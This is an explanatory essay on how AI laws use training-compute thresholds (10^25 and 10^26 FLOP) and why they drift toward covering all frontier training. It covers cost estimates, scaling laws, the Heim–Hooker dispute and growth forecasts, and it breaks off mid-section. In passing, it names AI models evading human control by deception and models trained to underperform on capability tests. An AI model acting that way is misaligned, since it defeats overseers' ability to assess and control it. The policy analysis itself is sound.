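# How AI laws based on training compute come to cover all frontier AI training

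## What a training-compute threshold is and which laws use one

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers set their values by training the model. During training, a program feeds the model a huge body of text, images or other data, compares the model's predictions with the data, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as one multiplication, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. A training-compute threshold is an amount of training compute specified in a law. Developers whose training runs exceed it take on a duty, become subject to a legal presumption or, in some proposals, face a ban.

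The two most important thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses the lower one. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the higher one, and three states have since put it into their own laws. The lawmakers behind these rules were concerned about severe harms, including biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to danger.

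Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with computing speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A fast cluster of chips running for a week and a slow one running for a year can perform the same number of operations, in which case a threshold applies equally to both.

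### Estimating the compute of a run

For large language models a standard approximation needs only two inputs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes roughly four more. The rule ignores some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active ones.

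Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little under two-fifths of the US one, so a model can be in the EU's top tier but outside the US definitions. With the same data, a model would have needed about 107 billion parameters to reach the EU threshold and about 1.07 trillion to reach the US one.

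A second method is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that peak the run achieves. A developer knows all of these figures before and after a run. Outsiders usually have to guess some of them, so most published compute figures for leading models are estimates.

### What a run at each line costs

The hardware method can also be used to estimate what a developer would spend on computation to reach each threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did this in March 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, at a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip would then perform about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 34.7 million chip-hours (about 72 days on 20,000 chips) and cost $69 million.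 Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and hardware failures, which gave $104 million for 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for 10^25. The same calculation for Nvidia's older A100 chip gave $119 million for 10^26 FLOP, before allowing for failures.

These are prices for one run, and a whole project costs a good deal more. OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly a fifth of 10^26 FLOP to train, which would cost about $20 million by Clark's arithmetic. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing it at "much more" than $100 million. The gap is probably due in part to older chips and in part to experiments and salaries.

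Reaching either threshold very likely costs less today, because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. If a dollar buys twice as many operations as in Clark's estimates, the two thresholds cost about $5 million and $52 million. But the prices large developers pay per chip-hour and the efficiency they achieve are mostly private, so any precise figure for 2026 would be a guess. The tenfold ratio between the thresholds is more certain. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run while many had spent more than $10 million, and so predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

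### The laws and their present status

Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers above the threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, the results of their adversarial safety tests, and their measures to meet safety goals. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the order's 10^26 threshold remains the reference point for most US state bills and also served as a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act. Congress had yet to enact a comprehensive framework for AI as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

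In the EU, a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks) is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP brings only documentation and copyright duties. The classification rule, *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments this year postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*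 (2026) lists the rules for general-purpose models among those the Commission would start enforcing on schedule.

California followed when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented the act as filling a gap left by the federal government. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, all frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the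 National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

New York and Illinois copied California's compute threshold and revenue test. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, goes further than California's law by barring large frontier developers from developing or releasing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

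Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Instrument | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status, December 2026 |
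|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, test results and safety measures to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In application since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
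| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; with revenue over $500 million, also a published risk framework | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | As in California; large developers also undergo independent audits | Takes effect January 2027; many duties from 2028 |

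The revoked order's reporting duty never led to a final rule. The other duties are to test, disclose and manage risk. None of the five instruments forbids a developer from training a model because of its size.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law about dangerous models could in principle list the dangerous abilities and require tests for them. The reasons for counting training operations instead are largely administrative, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains them at length.

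Two engineers with the same records should calculate about the same total for training compute, whatever chips the developer used, but two teams testing whether a model would be useful to a bioterrorist may well disagree, and most dangerous abilities have no standard test. A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because better prompting or later fine-tuning may bring the ability out. A developer who knows which test decides whether the law applies can also train a model to do badly on it.

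Timing matters at least as much. A developer must fix the size of the model and the amount of data before booking the chips, so it can work out in advance whether a training run will cross the threshold and put security in place before there is a model to steal. A test of abilities needs at least a partly trained model, and by then the developer has spent the money and someone could already steal the model.

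In principle, outsiders can also check the figure, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours can be converted into operations using the arithmetic above. Reporting by these companies would be fairly easy to run with only a small number of large providers. In practice, this is the weakest of the administrative arguments so far, because the industry has no agreed standard for measuring or reporting training compute, and a regulator without access to billing records or data centres has to rely on what the developer reports.

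A compute threshold was also attractive because only runs costing tens of millions of dollars could reach it, which left out universities, hobbyists and most start-ups without a separate exemption for each. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, explicitly included cost by covering a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computation had also cost more than $100 million.

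These reasons matter mainly because training compute is related to what a model can do. As compute increases, models' prediction errors fall fairly regularly, and the models tend to be able to do more. The link between compute and any particular ability is much less regular, so the article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some means of updating it.

### The line, the largest runs and hazard compute

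Whether such a filter catches the right models depends on how three quantities compare.

A legal compute threshold stays where lawmakers set it until someone with the authority changes it. The EU has given the Commission power to amend its threshold, and California requires a yearly review of its definitions.

When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above it (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute private. For example, Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although its reported ability to find thousands of software flaws led the White House to consider government review of such models before release.

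The last quantity, hazard compute, is the least training compute with which anyone could build a model that has a given dangerous ability at a given date. Lawmakers would most like to know this quantity, but it is the hardest to measure. It differs from one hazard to another, which is evidently why Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also changes over time, as developers learn to get more from each operation. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

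A hypothetical example shows how the three interact. Suppose the threshold is 10^26, the largest runs use 2 × 10^26, and a model useful for making a biological weapon takes at least 5 × 10^26. The law then covers the leading developers before any of them has built such a model, which is roughly what a precautionary rule should do. Suppose that a few years later the largest runs use 10^27 or more, every serious developer trains above the threshold, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to 5 × 10^25. The law now covers every frontier model, including any that cannot help with a weapon, and misses the smaller models that can. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would cover those smaller models, along with every other model of that size or larger.

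The real values of hazard compute and the speed at which it falls are both disputed. But if the real quantities move in the same directions, a rule that lawmakers wrote for dangerous abilities could end up covering all frontier AI training, whatever a given model can do. Whether that happens depends first on how well compute predicts which models are dangerous.

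## Why a compute line selects for general ability and not for a particular danger

Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act each describe the models that worried their drafters, then set a compute threshold that in practice determines which models the rules cover. The US order describes models that could perform dangerous tasks, but its threshold doesn't measure whether a model can do them. In the EU Act, even the description is about general ability.

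### Dangerous tasks in the US order

Section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control by deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards against misuse.

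Only the condition about tasks concerns danger, and a regulator could apply it only by testing a finished model or guessing about an unfinished one. The order left that problem to the Commerce Secretary, who was to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, whether a company had to report a model depended only on the number of operations used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 in general and 10^23 for biological models. It did not depend on the model's abilities, its number of parameters or the breadth of its training data. Taken literally, this interim rule would have covered a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a model that met every condition in section 3(k) and was trained with 5 × 10^25. The Commerce Department never issued a final rule, so the two thresholds remained the order's only working test of which models it covered.

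The operation count determined which companies had to report, but the reports themselves covered particular dangers. Companies above the line had to hand over the results of any adversarial tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things.

A less well-known part of the order also used compute as a proxy for danger. It covered foreigners who rent American cloud computers to train models that could help in cyberattacks, and it told the Secretary to determine which models had that potential. Until then, a model counted as having it if training took more than 10^26 operations on a sufficiently large and well-connected cluster. The order therefore used the same number for help with weapons, loss of human control and automated hacking, though the abilities behind these dangers are unlikely to all appear at the same scale.

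Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, tries the opposite approach by tying its scope to a particular danger. It calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model" based on its cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the order did not define the term, gave agencies 60 days to build the process, and made the review that follows voluntary.

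### The frontier as the object of the EU rule

The EU AI Act takes more steps to reach its compute threshold. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". It defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to those capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

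The definition of systemic risk mentions public health and safety, but the capability test does not depend on them. A model enters the top tier if it is as capable as the best models. The reason, given in the Act's preamble and reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

If every model on the market were harmless, the best few would still have high-impact capabilities, because they would match the most advanced models. Now suppose that the best models of 2026 could help someone build a weapon, and that the best models of 2029 are far more able. In 2029, the 2026 models would be just as useful for building the weapon, but they would no longer match the most advanced models. On a literal reading, the danger they pose might even stop being "systemic", because it would no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities.

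This depends on "most advanced" meaning most advanced at any given time. Heim and Koessler (2024) read it that way in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the most detailed academic defence of compute lines. They argue that if the drafters had meant the frontier at a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. Article 51 supports this reading, since it directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". There would be no obvious reason to do that if the law were aimed at a fixed level of danger.

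Under the Act, a provider whose model is above the compute line can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing such a risk. But designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the top tier. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for judging this, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. The model must also be general-purpose. A specialised tool for designing proteins probably fails that condition, however dangerous it is, because it cannot perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

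A measure based on test scores instead of compute can also select for general ability rather than a particular danger. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) took the scores of more than 30 models on four standard tests, covering multiple-choice questions across many subjects, hard science questions, hard mathematics and short programming tasks. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. They interpret that combination as general capability. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus a constant of 5.25. The science questions have the largest weight (3.27) and the programming tasks the smallest (1.98).

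A regulator would pick a reference model and put every model that scores at least as high in the most advanced group. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off was 0.99. None of the four tests measures how useful a model would be for a weapon or an attack, and the study warns that coding tests would not be suitable for assessing biological abilities. It also recommends updating the cut-off every six months so that it keeps separating the most advanced group from the rest, which means a model could leave the group without being changed.

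The study does not represent the Commission's position, but it interprets the definition accurately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a companion study co-written by Heim, goes further. It recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a specific level of capability, which becomes harder as algorithms improve. For this purpose, it recommends raising the EU line to 10^26, because the current 10^25 line covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

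Targeting the frontier is a defensible choice for a law. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the developers of frontier language models have consistently used the most compute, so dangers that nobody has yet seen will probably appear in their models first. A government that wants early warning should watch those models. But this argument is only about where a dangerous ability first appears, and a government can't use it to decide which models have that ability a few years later.

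### From operations to danger

A compute line can identify dangerous models only if more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error brings broad ability, and broad ability includes dangerous abilities. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

The effect of compute on prediction error is well established. It follows what researchers call a scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

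L is the error (or "loss") on text the model has not seen, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to data. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the error above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what was left. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower error fairly consistently. The relationship holds for a given architecture and training method, and a new architecture can change the constants. The curve is also smooth, with no jump at 10^25 or 10^26, so there is no reason in the formula to put a line at either.

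The evidence that lower prediction error brings greater ability is good for average performance but weak for particular tasks. A study of benchmark results that Hobbhahn and colleagues build on found that three components account for 97% of the variation in language models' scores, and that this compressed measure of ability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. So there seems to be something like general ability that increases with compute. But Erben and colleagues conclude that compute predicts performance on individual tasks unreliably, and that training technique may matter more for specialised abilities.

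Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that improves suddenly with scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its smaller models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a test giving partial credit would show gradual improvement. They may be right about the underlying process, but this is of limited help to a regulator because, as the article argues, all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The same presumably goes for whether a recipe for a pathogen works. On some tasks, models got worse with scale, although Heim and Koessler note that further scaling reversed the decline in some cases.

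The step from broad ability to danger is the least supported by measurement. Heim and Koessler give two arguments for it. Many abilities can be used for good or bad purposes, so a model that is better at programming will tend to be better at hacking. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure can do more harm. Both arguments are plausible, but Heim and Koessler also list factors that change the risk even if the model stays the same, including how many malicious people want to use it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

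Some harms do grow measurably with scale. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known critique of these rules, cites findings that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more rare items from their training data, which can leak private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and they are not the harms that led lawmakers to set compute thresholds.

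If each step from compute to danger were a linear relationship with its own independent noise, the correlations would multiply, and the overall correlation would be weaker than that of any single step. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.33, and compute would account for about a ninth of the variation in danger. The real relationships are neither linear nor known this precisely, but the calculation shows how compute can track general ability quite well and still predict any one hazard poorly.

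### The dispute between Heim and Koessler and Hooker

Heim and Koessler call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" and cite Hooker in support. But they argue that no other measure available before training begins does better, so compute should serve as a first filter and little more. They add that the measure is hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods also gets a less able model. Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and is changing so fast, that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk.

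Hooker's most concrete evidence is that small models often beat large ones. The best models with at most 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, rose from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, uses the same comparison to argue that compute does not equal capability.

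These comparisons are by number of parameters, however, and the laws count operations. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the 6 × N × D formula, that is roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. The smaller model still won with about a fifth of the compute, so Hooker's point holds, but the gap is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in parameters. Part of the leaderboard's improvement probably also came from developers training small models on far more data. Both models also fall below the EU line. The comparison shows that compute is an unreliable way to rank models when they differ several-fold in compute and were built by different teams. It is weaker evidence on whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 from the same year.

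The two papers use the same estimate of gains made after the main training run but draw opposite conclusions from it. Techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker concludes that a count of training operations misses much of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler reply that these techniques also improve large models, sometimes by more, so a small model is unlikely to jump several generations ahead. They suggest setting the compute line about ten times lower as a buffer.

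Both conclusions can be right, because Heim and Koessler's evidence supports compute as a measure of a model's relative position, while Hooker's counts against it as a measure of absolute danger. This difference seems to explain most of the dispute. Suppose a new technique makes training 20 times more efficient for every model. The ranking by compute does not change, so a rule meant to find the most advanced models works as well as before. But a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP now performs like an older one trained with 10^26, so a rule meant to find every model above some level of danger misses many of them.

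Even ranking models' general ability by training compute has become less reliable since 2024. That year, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute budget for the R1 model on this later stage, and they conclude that the link between the main run and a model's abilities has weakened. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute when running a model could also make one below a threshold as powerful as those above it, although the gains tend to level off unless researchers find a way around this.

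One of Hooker's technical points arguably supports using compute to identify a particular danger. Hooker writes that small models already learn the common patterns in their data, and that extra size mostly helps them learn the rare ones. Hooker presents this as a sign of inefficiency, but detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen is rare in ordinary text, so on this account one would expect to find it in large models. The same paper also contains the counter-argument that a user can give a small model the rare material directly, by connecting it to a search tool or pasting whole books into its input.

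Hooker also objects that compute lines treat two models with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. That is true of all these lines, but in the US order it was at least consistent with the definition, which deliberately included models with safeguards. Someone who steals or downloads a model can often remove its safety training.

Cohere contrasts compute lines with thresholds for low birth weight and for obstacles near airports, where the measured quantity has a clear and well-tested relationship to the harm. Heim and Koessler prefer a comparison with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold identifies platforms big enough to be worth a regulator's time, without implying that a platform becomes dangerous at 45 million users. A compute line does the same for models, but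 as a test for a particular danger it has far less evidence behind it than the birth-weight threshold.

### A compute line for one hazard

If the trouble is that general models can do too many things, one might expect a compute line to work better inside a single field. The US order contained such a line, at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, meaning strings that record the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins. (The EU's guidelines use 10^23 as well, but as a sign that a model is general-purpose.)

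The order did not explain why it set this line a thousand times lower, but the likely reason is that specialised biological models are small, and a line at 10^26 would have missed all of them. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that tools for a particular biological task, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models.

Very few models exceeded the 10^23 line at first. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model estimated to be above it. Hooker, drawing on the same 2024 survey of biological models, says that xTrimoPGLM, a large protein model, exceeded the line by a factor of six and that many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker judged that these models did not look decidedly riskier than earlier generations. That judgement was not based on a misuse test, so it does not prove the models harmless. But if the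 line was supposed to mark the point where biological risk jumps, xTrimoPGLM crossed it with no visible jump.

Galactica-120B, which Meta trained mostly on scientific text, shows how a compute line could also miss a dangerous model. It can work with protein and other biological sequences, but they were not the main part of its training data, so Hooker expects that only the general line of 10^26 FLOP would have applied. Meta trained Galactica on about 450 billion tokens, which by the formula is roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or three times the biological line and about 1/300 of the general one. Nobody has shown that Galactica could help make a weapon, and it probably could not. But a model that could, trained on the same mixture of data with the same compute, would also have fallen below the general line.

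The word "primarily" also made the lower line easy to avoid. Hooker points out that a developer could move a model to the higher line by keeping biological data below half of the total. A developer could have used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 40% of them on biological sequences, without having to report it. The biological part alone would have used 360 times the compute that triggered reporting for a specialised model.

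The deeper problem is that the line counted operations on biological data and did not measure hazard, so it treated a model of crop genomes the same as a model of dangerous viruses. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute lines for general models, are unsure about a line for specialised biological tools. Researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools, data quality matters much more to what they can do, and training them is cheap enough that any line low enough to be useful could cover a great many developers. They think a line might make more sense for language models trained on a lot of biological data, but there is little evidence on scaling for those either.

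To catch a model like Galactica by compute alone, lawmakers would have to lower the general line to about 3 × 10^23 operations. A training run of that size costs roughly $300,000 by Clark's 2024 arithmetic. The rule would then cover every general-purpose model above that line, and nearly all of those models have no special ability in biology.

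## How growing training budgets carry more models over a fixed line

A fixed compute line covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute to train them. The leading companies cross it first. Other developers follow after a delay that depends on how far behind they are and how fast training runs are growing.

Suppose the largest runs grow by a factor of g each year, and another developer's runs are always k times smaller. That developer will cross a fixed line later than the leaders by

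t = ln k / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts how many yearly multiplications by g it takes to make up a factor of k. For a developer ten times behind (k = 10) and runs that grow fourfold a year (g = 4), it gives 2.30 / 1.39, or about 1.7 years. A developer a hundred times behind takes twice as long, about 3.3 years. The level of the line doesn't appear in the formula, so the delay is the same at 10^25 as at 10^26.

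Fourfold growth now looks slightly low. In *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, a developer using a tenth of the leaders' compute crosses the threshold about 1.4 years (17 months) after they do. The confidence interval gives a delay of between 1.3 and 1.7 years.

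Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year. Together, these multiply training compute by about 5.2 a year, close to the overall figure. Better chips alone would also move developers over a line, but more slowly. A developer whose budget never grew would cross a line set at ten times the compute of its current runs in just under six years.

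Developers grow less smoothly than the formula assumes. GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, came out in March 2023 and used about twice that much training compute. A developer then training at a tenth of GPT-4's scale needed 4.8 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP, which takes about a year at fivefold annual growth. The French start-up Mistral, founded after GPT-4 came out, released a model just above the line in February 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed models above 10^25 FLOP from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco.

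There are two reasons to expect g to fall. First, longer training times account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if training times stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. Second, Epoch AI notes that the top companies have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows because they use only part of that supply. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth would delay the crossings but not prevent them. If g fell to 2.5, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would cross the line 2.5 years after them instead of 1.4.

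Spending at the leading companies has shown little sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover all computation, including running models for customers, so they are only indirect evidence about the size of training runs.

### How large the largest runs are

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, so even at the best grade, Grok 4 could have used anywhere from 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

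A bigger uncertainty is whether some company has trained a larger model without disclosing its compute. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, it would now be about 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 17 times the compute used for Grok 4. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Using Clark's figure for hourly output per chip, a run of that size would occupy the entire site for about 80 days. That is possible but seems unlikely, since the owner also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. A tenth of the site running for three months would produce a little under 10^27 FLOP, and several companies could probably afford a run of that size. A reasonable guess for the largest run at the end of 2026 is therefore around 10^27 FLOP, though it could easily be off by a factor of three or more in either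 direction.

This would mean that single runs have grown more slowly since early 2025 than the long-term average suggests. Grok 3, released in February 2025, already used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers part of an explanation. Evaluators did not find Grok 4, which had a very large training run, markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The big companies have also been putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to another huge run.

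When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, they set the line at 10^25 FLOP. That was about a fifth of the compute used to train the largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The line is now probably between 1% and 2% of the compute used in the largest training run.

| Date | Largest run | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
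| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 48% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 20% |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.2% |
| December 2026, largest known | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2% |
| December 2026, guess from hardware | Undisclosed | 10^27 | 1% |
| December 2026, if fivefold growth had continued | Hypothetical | 8.5 × 10^27 | 0.1% |

The US line of 10^26 is now where the EU line was in 2023, at a fifth of the largest known run.

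### How many models are above each line

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers checked recent releases from the leading companies, the top of the main benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models. They identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. They named another 22 that they believed were below that threshold but could not rule out.

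Epoch's researchers calculate training compute directly when a developer has published enough detail. For many models, they have to estimate it from test scores. For each test, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. When they tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is a large error for a model near the line. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line, but the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

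Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and Epoch labels only nine of those estimates as high-precision. Epoch included the eight models without an estimate because they perform better than models known to be near or above the line and their developers have enough chips. Only two of the 25 exceed 10^26: Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, although CSIS, also using Epoch's data, counted it among three models above 10^26 in May 2026. Epoch's estimates for individual models evidently differ between versions of its data.

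This also helps explain why two Tech Jack Solutions reports from spring 2026 disagree. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, from April, gives 12 models and *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gives more than 30, though both credit Epoch. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had already reported over 30 models as of June 2025, and a cumulative count can't fall, so the 12 are probably a subset. Epoch's list yields 9, 25, 33 or 55 models depending on how much uncertainty one accepts, so the apparent doubling between April and May was very likely a change in what people were counting. CSIS's total of about 18 models above 10^25 is presumably a subset as well.

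The best-supported figure is therefore 33 models by mid-2025, and it is unknown how many have been added since. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. If they kept up that pace, the total would be around 70 by now.

These model counts differ from the number the EU can regulate. Some of the models are available only in China, and it is unclear whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora count as general-purpose. The counts also leave out companies that may take on duties of their own by substantially modifying someone else's model.

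### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each line by the end of each year to 2028. They assumed that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of 3.4 (from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction) and 6.3 (from the historical growth in training compute). They also assumed that training released models would use 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

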